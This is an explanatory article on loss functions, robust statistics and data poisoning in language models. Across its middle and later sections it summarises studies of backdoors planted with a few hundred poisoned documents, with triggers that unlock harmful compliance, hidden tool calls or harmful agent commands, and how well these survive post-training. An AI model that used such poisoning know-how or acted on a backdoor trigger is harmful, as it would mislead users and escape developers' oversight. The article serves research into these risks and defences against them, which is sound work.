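# Why ordinary loss functions let unusual and poisoned training examples steer large language models

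## What is a loss function, and what makes one robust?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly changing the weights to make whatever actually came next more probable. The loss function is the score that training reduces, and it measures how badly the model predicted the text.

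Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how the loss function determines how far a single outlier can move a result. The issue matters again for language models because much of their training text comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish and some text is wrong, garbled or planted.

### How a language model learns from text

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a whole word, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a word such as "learning" more commonly splits into two tokens, "learn" and "-ing". To illustrate the scale, they cite Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

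The probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes a term of its own:

loss on one token = −log p(the token that came next, given the tokens before it)

The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and 13.8 for one in a million. It is zero for a perfect prediction and has no upper limit.

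Zeng and colleagues calculate the loss for the whole training set by adding up these terms over every token of every document and dividing by the number of documents. This gives every document the same weight, so a token from a page of spam counts as much as one from a carefully edited encyclopaedia article.

Training starts from random weights. The computer takes a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction of weight change that would increase the loss fastest and the rate of that increase. It moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with the next mini-batch. None of these steps depends on who wrote a text or whether it is true. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes training as a descent through a landscape, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss.

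Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from the huge general collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions. The formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that both stages raise the log-probability of the tokens in the data, except that fine-tuning on answers scores only the answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which instead uses a reward for good outputs. The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning has also blurred. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models now go through a "midtraining" stage of hundreds of billions of tokens between the two.

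It helps to know what cross-entropy would produce if training could push it as low as it will go. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the answer for a model flexible enough to represent any function at all. Such a model would reproduce the frequencies of its training text:

p(token, given context) = (times the token followed the context) / (times the context occurred)

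Every occurrence counts once, so a continuation that followed a context three times in a thousand gets a probability of 0.003. If the context occurred only once in the collection, its single continuation gets a probability of 1. Izzo points out that strings of even 20 tokens rarely recur.

Real models only partly reach this target. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a family built for research, with the actual counts in their training data. In a sample ranging from common to rare strings, the largest model matched the counts almost perfectly for about a fifth of the strings, but a long tail showed large differences. Agreement generally rose with model size and training. The counting formula is best read as a description of what the loss pushes a model towards, since a working model also applies what it has learned in one context to others.

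### One wild value, several losses

A small example shows how the choice of loss changes the effect of outliers. Suppose we want the single number m that best represents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 3. If a lost decimal point turns the 5 into 500, the mean jumps to 102, which is far from all five values, while the median stays at 3.

Each of these two summaries minimises a loss. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(xᵢ − m)². The derivative of that sum with respect to m is −2Σ(xᵢ − m), which is zero only where the deviations above and below m cancel. Each value therefore pulls on m in proportion to its distance from m. Here the mean is 102. The value 500 lies 398 above it, and the other four lie 101, 100, 99 and 98 below it, for a total of 398.

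The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, Σ|xᵢ − m|. Raising m slightly increases the distance to every value below it and decreases the distance to every value above it, all by the same amount. The sum stops falling when as many values lie below m as above. How far each value lies from m doesn't matter, so 500 counts as one value above the middle, just as 5 did. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves both results in general.

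So for the same data, the choice of loss determines whether a single bad value moves the answer by 99 or not at all. A loss is robust if an example that fits badly has a limited or vanishing effect on the result.

The theory goes back to Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, who recalled that Gauss had adopted squared errors and the bell curve mainly because they made the mathematics convenient. Huber supposed that most observations follow a bell curve Φ but that a fraction ε come from some unknown source H:

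F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

He then looked at all estimates that minimise a sum Σρ(xᵢ − m) for some function ρ, and searched for the one whose variance in large samples is smallest in the worst case. For an error of size r, the answer is the function now known as Huber's loss:

ρ(r) = ½r² when |r| < k

ρ(r) = k|r| − ½k² when |r| ≥ k

The loss grows with the square of an error up to a threshold k, and linearly beyond it. The choice of k depends on how much contamination one expects. A very large k gives the mean, and the estimate approaches the median as k shrinks to zero. With k = 10, the estimate for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 is 5, and it would still be 5 if the last value were five million.

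Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, set out a general way to measure such effects. Let F be the distribution of the data and T the procedure that turns data into a result. Mix in a tiny share ε of data placed exactly at the point x (written δₓ), and see how much the result moves per unit of added data:

IC(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

This is the influence function, which Hampel called the influence curve. For a mean of μ, the mixture has the mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the formula reduces to x − μ, a straight line that rises without limit. Hampel (1973) explains in *Robust Estimation* that, for any estimate of Huber's type, the curve is a multiple of the slope of ρ. The steepness of the loss far from the centre therefore shows how an outlier will affect the estimate. Influence functions have since been applied well beyond averages. Fisher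 (2025), in *Statistical Methods toward Trustworthy AI*, derives error bounds for influence estimates in models that include the attention-based type used in today's language models.

The slope can keep growing, which makes influence unbounded, or level off, which makes it bounded. It can also rise and then fall back to zero, so that a sufficiently distant example has no effect. Statisticians call such a loss "redescending". Hampel proposed one whose slope rises until the error reaches 2.5 times the typical deviation, stays flat until 4.5 times, and then declines to zero at 9.5 times.

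| Loss | Slope as the error grows | Influence | Result for 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | keeps growing | unbounded | 102 |
| Absolute | constant | bounded | 3 |
| Huber, k = 10 | grows to 10, then constant | bounded | 5 |
| Hampel's redescending | grows, levels off, returns to zero | zero for distant values | 2.5 |

The 2.5 in the last row is simply the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 500 has dropped out. (A computer that began its search at 500 could get stuck there, since from that position the other four values are the distant ones.)

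The differences are smaller on real data, but they remain. Hampel reanalysed ten measurements comparing two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of bell-shaped data. One value, 4.6, was far from the rest. The mean was 1.58, the median 1.30 and the redescending estimate 1.29.

The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of odd data. How much bad data it takes to make a result worthless is a separate property, the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it for a sample of n values as the smallest share k/n such that replacing k of the values can push the estimate arbitrarily far:

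breakdown point = (1/n) × min{k : changing k values can move T without limit}

One corrupted value is enough to break the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, or 1/5 in the example. The median's breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. That gives 3/5 for five values and approaches one half in large samples. Some texts instead report the largest share of corrupted values that an estimate can withstand. Under that convention, which *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) follows, the figures for the example are 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median. Bounding the influence is enough to secure a high breakdown point. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that estimates like his own reach one half and that redescending ones typically reach one half or slightly less.

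### Four kinds of odd example

A statistician who finds a number with a missing decimal point wants to remove that number. Outliers in text, meaning training examples unlike most of the others, are harder to judge because they may have quite different causes.

An unusual training example may be rare but true, like the only page on the web that describes a village's dialect. Hampel saw the same difficulty with incomes. A handful of enormous incomes belong in the data, and anyone who wants the average income cannot throw them away. For such cases, he advised people to take great care with the extreme values and otherwise to "hope and pray".

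A training example may contain an honest mistake, such as a wrong date or a miscopied digit. Hampel concluded from the surveys available in 1973 that data sets usually contain 5 to 10% wrong values. An example may also be random noise, such as the output of a broken scanner. Errors in random directions tend to cancel out when there are many of them.

Finally, an example may be poisoned, meaning someone planted or altered it to change what the model learns. The effects of poisoned examples need not cancel out, because an attacker can make them all push the model in the same direction. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests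 it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

It may not be possible to tell from a single document which kind it is. In one of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned text consisted of a normal opening, a trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. Those tokens were noise except that they followed the trigger. Backdoors also fit poorly with the idea of a breakdown point, because the attacker wants the model to keep working normally when the trigger is absent.

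Cross-entropy does not distinguish between the four kinds. If the model gave a token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9 whether the token is a little-known fact, a slip, a scanning error or part of an attack. An online essay, *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, criticizes this feature of training more generally. It concedes that a model trained to predict text forms abstractions, but says "it abstracts indiscriminately", whereas people discard most of what they perceive. The essay mainly disputes the hope of reaching superintelligence by training models to predict text. Its argument also suggests a narrower thesis, that odd examples change the model more than they should because standard training has no step for judging an example untrustworthy.

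The first half of that thesis is close to a plain description of the formula, though developers do filter and weight their data before applying the loss. The second half does not follow from the first, because equal weight is not necessarily excessive weight. Izzo's counting formula is a mean of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each time a token followed the context and a 0 for each time it did not, so it cannot include an outlier like 500. If a thousand other examples share the context, one odd example shifts the ideal probability by about a thousandth, which is hard to call excessive.

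If unusual examples do have outsized effects, equal weighting alone doesn't explain them. The most obvious additional explanation is that these examples appear in contexts where there are almost no others to average over. A poisoned trigger can create such a context, but so can a rare fact, and a loss that gave less weight to every surprising example would discount both.

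## How few examples have been enough to change a language model?

If odd examples influence a model because they appear in contexts that little other text shares, the total amount of other text should hardly matter, and a small number of documents could change even a very large model. Most earlier research on poisoning instead assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that means planting billions of them, which few attackers could manage. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested attacks that use a fixed number of documents.

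### Training from scratch

The team trained 72 models from random weights, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

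The backdoor was simple and was meant to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers liked it mainly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, because it shows up only after developers have trained the model to refuse such requests.

To measure success, the team used perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss in another form:

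perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 text openings it had not seen in training, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

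The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data. The table combines these figures with the curves Anthropic published in its account of the work.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
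|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had by far the largest share of poisoned training data but showed the weakest effect. Doubling the poison to 500 documents made the results much more similar across model sizes, and all four models ended with a rise of between about 355 and 460. It did not make the gibberish much worse.

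The backdoor also appeared suddenly. In the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, the trigger had little effect until the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity then climbed steeply, reaching 450 to 600 by the time the model had seen 200 to 300 of them. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents ended just before the point where perplexity began to climb in the others. They seem to have failed narrowly, and the minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250 documents.

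The figure of 250 documents somewhat understates how much the models had to learn from. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish following the trigger, so each one supplied many hundreds of loss terms that all favoured the same behaviour. A short comment with one wrong fact would supply far fewer.

### Number or share?

Large models tend to learn from fewer examples than small ones do, so their quicker learning could have hidden a real diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text help separate the two effects because they vary the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. The 600-million-weight models were trained on 6 to 24 billion tokens, and this fourfold increase in clean text made little difference, with gibberish setting in after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all of them.

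Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor with a more specific effect than gibberish, switching the text from English to German after a trigger. They took a version of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model saved halfway through its original training and continued training it on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned, depending on the run. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even though those with a lower share had also been trained on much more clean text.

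The model did need more poisoned examples in total when the team packed more of them into each mini-batch. The team hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data, and that packing uses up the examples in fewer updates. They expect the effect to matter little for real attacks, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized collection would rarely land in the same mini-batch.

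In the most extreme version, every example in the mini-batch was poisoned. Four such mini-batches produced a strong backdoor, regardless of whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 normal ones. But at 1,024 sequences each, four mini-batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many more than 250. Even when the number needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, it can vary a lot with the behaviour and how training presents it.

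The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on how often the backdoor worked. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In the language-switching version of that experiment, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

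The team also searched for formulas that fit these results. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed barely grows with the size of the data set, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm. The team cautions that many other formulas would fit about as well.

In the Llama experiment, the team included, for every poisoned example, a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The data they increased so much were ordinary, harmless instructions. These did not show the model any other response to the trigger, which is probably why adding more of them did not dilute the backdoor.

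Later work on fine-tuning supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The backdoor triggered hidden tool calls, meaning that the model, working as an agent, used outside software without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as a working backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at around 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

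*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 15 or fewer in a related model with 7 billion. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model. The data set was also small, so the 23 examples made up 4.2% of it. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% however many poisoned examples there were, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

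That study and a much larger one both suggest that bigger models are easier to poison during fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible, picking up harmful behaviour from minimal exposure. This evidence doesn't show that 250 documents, or even fewer, would be enough to poison the pretraining of today's largest models. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and uses far less data than pretraining, and the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights. Anthropic itself said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue at larger scales.

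The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for backdoors, but not for every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how well models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data, and found that overall prediction quality falls as the corrupted share grows.

### Does the change last?

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters less if later training removes it. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly and only partially. In three models that had all switched languages almost every time at first, it faded at different speeds. One model's backdoor weakened faster than another's early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three cases, the team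 did not try to explain the differences.

The order of the examples also mattered in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the Llama backdoor. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more worked well. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning if little clean training followed, but not at the end. The team had no good explanation for this, but guessed that the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn.

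They also imitated safety training on a small scale by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, because answering in German stood in for bad behaviour in these experiments. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar fine-tuning brought it close to zero in Pythia.

This is encouraging, but the corrective examples trained the model directly against the unwanted behaviour. Real safety training does something similar for harmful answers, but developers would have no reason to train against a behaviour that nobody suspected. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the full series of stages that turns a pretrained model into a product. They considered the earlier evidence inconclusive because backdoors that produce gibberish had survived some post-training,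 while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly had not.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on good answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The resulting agents carried out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the backdoor made them issue a harmful command when the trigger was present.

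In the 4-billion-weight model, clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest version of the backdoor. Its trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. A second version, triggered by a rare string placed in an unrelated task, had a final success rate of 10.5%. Both rates rose with model size. With the naturally occurring trigger, the final rate was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one.

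Hu and colleagues measured these percentages generously, giving the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counting a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They argue that this is appropriate because an agent in use might encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. But a rate of 10.5% on this measure means that the agent behaved normally in the great majority of individual attempts.

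Their experiment also used far more poison than the one with 250 documents, since 0.1% of the tokens came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the final agent issued the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, compared with none when the trigger was absent. This was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. The backdoor seems to have survived, but its effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, where 250 documents worked almost every time. We also can't tell from the study whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this more complicated behaviour, because every model trained on the same amount of text and the two always changed together.

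Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that later training removed more of the poisoning's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they planted text in the pretraining data that favoured one of two named entities, then measured how often the model preferred that entity. In their smallest model, with 65 million weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate from 55.3% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning on instructions shrank the gap between poisoned and clean models from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, leaving about 40% of the effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% remained.

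In one study, the larger models ended up with stronger backdoors after post-training, while in the other they kept less of what the poison had taught them. The experiments differ in so many ways that these results may not conflict. A general preference between two entities can affect many ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to shift it, whereas clean fine-tuning data may never contain a backdoor's trigger. Neither study tested this explanation, and the models in the second were mostly smaller than those in the first.

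### Changes that need no trigger

Poisoned text can also alter what a model says about an ordinary subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well on standard tests of medical knowledge as models trained on the original data.

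In the test with the smallest dose, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to details quoted by the journalist Victor Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists two model sizes, and the 100 billion tokens match the amount of training text for the larger, which had 4 billion weights. Many of the other runs used models with 1.3 billion weights and poisoned a much larger share of the tokens, 0.5% or 1%. The researchers judged harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models had written.

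The 4.8% increase from 2,000 articles is small compared with the effect of 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, though the measures are too different for a precise comparison. A gap in this direction is to be expected. The Pile includes a large amount of medical research, so a model is trained on plenty of accurate text about vaccines alongside the misinformation, but no comparable body of text shows normal continuations after an invented trigger. It is still striking that so little misinformation had a measurable effect in a field with so much accurate text.

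Even true training examples can have surprising effects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names of American birds from an 1838 edition of John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. Each example asked for a species of bird and gave one of the old names as the answer. After this training, the model took on a 19th-century persona that extended well beyond birds.

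All of these names were once in real use, so a filter for false or malicious examples would have removed none of them. The model apparently treated the old names as a sign of the period it was supposed to be speaking in. That is a plausible inference from the examples alone, because an assistant in the 1830s would have used those names, and nothing in the data showed that the developers wanted only the bird names to change.

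The bird-name experiment shows how far a narrow lesson can spread, but not how much a few outliers can do in a large and varied collection. The bird names made up the whole fine-tuning set, so no other examples in it pulled the model back towards the present. The effect also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in models with openly available weights. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on 600 examples of this kind, each marked with a trigger name, and at most 10% of the answers to prompts with that name showed the persona. Mixing in current bird names made the effect much stronger.

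Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that fine-tuning on harmless but statistically unusual examples can also seriously weaken a model's safety training.

### The role of the loss function

All of these studies trained their models with standard losses. They used cross-entropy for pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues used the usual preference-training and reinforcement-learning objectives for the later stages. The results show that a few examples can have a large effect under standard training. But none of the studies also trained models on the same poisoned data with a robust loss and counted how many examples it took to change them, so the results don't show whether the loss function is responsible.

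Some of the results point to influences other than the loss function. When Souly and colleagues changed only the size of the weight updates in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate went from 20 at the largest setting to 90 at the smallest. The order of the examples and their concentration in mini-batches also changed the outcome, again with the same loss function. Cross-entropy could still be why so few examples are enough, but finding out requires examining how strongly it makes the weights respond to a token to which the model gave a low probability.

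## How strongly does one surprising token change the weights?

Training moves the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which levels off as a token becomes less likely, even though cross-entropy itself keeps rising without limit. An absurd token therefore need not change the model far more than a merely unlikely one.

### The gradient on the logits

A language model's last layer gives every token j in the vocabulary a raw score zⱼ, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

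pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Write t for the token that actually came next. Putting the formula into −log pₜ splits the loss into two parts:

loss = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The first part has a slope of −1 with respect to the observed token's logit and zero with respect to every other. The slope of the second part with respect to zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is just pⱼ. Together they give:

gradient on zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 for the observed token

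gradient on zⱼ = pⱼ for every other token

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot vector for the token that occurred. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares this with ordinary regression, where the gradient is also the difference between an estimate and an observation.

Suppose a model has only four possible next tokens after "The colour of sand is", and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6, "brown" 0.3, "grey" 0.099 and "vermilion" 0.001. If the training text continues with "vermilion", the gradients on the four logits are 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and −0.999. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit of "vermilion" rises and the other three fall, with that of the most likely token, "yellow", falling fastest.

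If we could adjust these logits directly, in steps of exactly one times the gradient, repeating the same example would raise the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001 to 0.004, 0.017, 0.06, 0.19, 0.41 and 0.60 in six steps. The fourth step would start from 0.06, where the gradient on the token's logit is still 0.94. Real training changes weights instead of logits, but the arithmetic shows the general pattern that the push towards a surprising token stays near full strength until the token is no longer very surprising.

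### An unbounded loss with a bounded gradient

| Probability of the observed token | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Between the last two rows, the loss doubles but the gradient grows by only a tenth of one per cent. The gradient across all the logits together is also limited. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, for a vocabulary of N tokens, its length lies between √(N/(N−1)) × (1 − p) and √2 × (1 − p). It reaches the upper limit when the model has put all its remaining probability on a single wrong token. Even the most surprising token therefore can't produce a gradient on the logits longer than about 1.41.

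*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the gradient of squared error has no such limit. This is why the value 500 could pull the mean so far in the example with five numbers.

Published explanations often blame the wrong property. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, attribute cross-entropy's sensitivity to wrong labels partly to its being unbounded, and *Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* (2019) likewise calls it "unbounded and non-robust". But absolute error is unbounded too, and the median it produces is robust. An outlier's pull depends on the slope, which levels off for both absolute error and cross-entropy. (The contrast with squared error also depends on the output having no limits. *Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* points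 out that squared error is itself bounded when the model's output can only range between fixed values.)

Zhang and Sabuncu write the gradient for an example as −(1/p)∇p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the label and ∇p is its gradient. The factor 1/p means that cross-entropy implicitly gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. This is consistent with the limit of 1.41, even though 1/p is a million for a one-in-a-million token, because the slope of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is tiny for such a token. Multiplying the two gives 1 − p, as before. They consider the extra weight useful when the data are clean, because it concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn, and harmful when labels are wrong. The loss they propose, generalised cross-entropy, reduces this extra weight.

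Cross-entropy is not robust for two reasons. The first is that its gradient never falls back towards zero for extreme values, as that of Hampel's redescending loss does, so a token with a probability of one in a billion keeps almost the maximum pull, even if it is an error. The second is that well-predicted tokens have almost no pull, whereas every value pulls equally hard on a median. When a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, the gradient on its logit has a size of 0.001, so it takes about a thousand such tokens to match one with a probability near zero.

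This imbalance can help the model learn the correct proportions. Imagine 1,000 passages with the same context, of which 999 continue with "yellow" and one with "vermilion". Once the model's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the odd passage pushes the logit of "vermilion" up by 0.999. Each of the others pushes it down by 0.001, for a total of 0.999. The pushes cancel, and the probabilities match the proportions in Izzo's counting formula. Without the larger gradient, the model would give "vermilion" a probability below 0.001. The imbalance can cause trouble if the ordinary passages are missing, or if the push in one context also changes the model's answers in others.

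### From the logits to the weights

Before the last layer, the model has condensed the whole context into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Larger models use several thousand. The last layer stores a list of the same length, wⱼ, for every token in the vocabulary, and calculates the logit zⱼ by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, written wⱼ · h. The gradient on these output weights, given in *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) among others, follows directly:

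gradient on wⱼ = (gradient on zⱼ) × h

A training step of size η therefore adds η(1 − p)h to the observed token's output weights. That change remains in place for every other context. If another context has the hidden state h′, the observed token's logit there rises by

η × (1 − p) × (h · h′)

The last factor measures how much the two hidden states overlap. "The colour of sand is" and "the colour of polluted water is" probably produce similar hidden states, so training on one can change the model's predictions for the other. If two hidden states don't overlap at all, the product is zero, and updating the last layer on one context doesn't change the predictions for the other.

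The formula also shows that limiting the error at the logits doesn't fully limit the change to the weights. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) shows that, for a single layer of this kind, the size of the gradient equals the size of the error multiplied by the size of the input. An unusually large hidden state would therefore produce an unusually large update. Most current language models reduce this risk by rescaling the hidden state to a roughly standard size just before the last layer.

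To reach the earlier layers, the error has to pass back through the output weights. The gradient on the hidden state is the sum of all the wⱼ, each multiplied by the gradient on its logit:

gradient on h = (average of the wⱼ, weighted by the predicted probabilities) − wₜ

A training step moves the hidden state towards the output weights of the token that appeared and away from those of the tokens the model expected. *E0* (2025), a paper on robot control, notes that the length of the hidden state's gradient is also limited. The limit depends on the lengths of the output weight vectors wⱼ, however wrong the prediction was. Each earlier layer then multiplies the gradient by its own derivatives and passes it back.

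Yang and colleagues argue that the gradient at every layer stays between two limits proportional to 1 − p. The upper limit holds as long as no layer can amplify the gradient without bound. Their proof of the lower limit requires every layer to preserve some minimum share of the gradient passed back to it. The output layer isn't guaranteed to do this, because it compresses an error with one number for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, into the few thousand numbers of the hidden state.

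Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the compression in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They found that 95–99% of the gradient's length lies in directions that the output layer does not pass back. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add, and the surviving part is still roughly 10–30% as long as the original gradient. In the largest Llama model they examined, the gradient's entry for the observed token kept its sign, so the push in favour of that token survives.

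Godey and Artzi consider this loss of gradient a serious defect that slows training. Murugan (2026) disagrees in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, arguing that the part of the gradient that doesn't pass back still trains the output weights. When Murugan removed that part from the output weights' updates in a small model, the loss on new text rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the most damaging change in that set of experiments. The dispute matters little for outliers, because the compression affects plausible and implausible tokens alike and so gives no protection against implausible ones.

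The link between surprise and gradient size seems to hold through the whole network. Yang and colleagues found that in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p. They were using reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, where the model generates its own text and the training objective amounts to cross-entropy with each token's term multiplied by a factor that reflects the reward. When they updated the model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the overall pattern of changes closely resembled that of a full update. Tokens with probabilities above 0.75 shifted more in that test than when they trained the model on those tokens alone.

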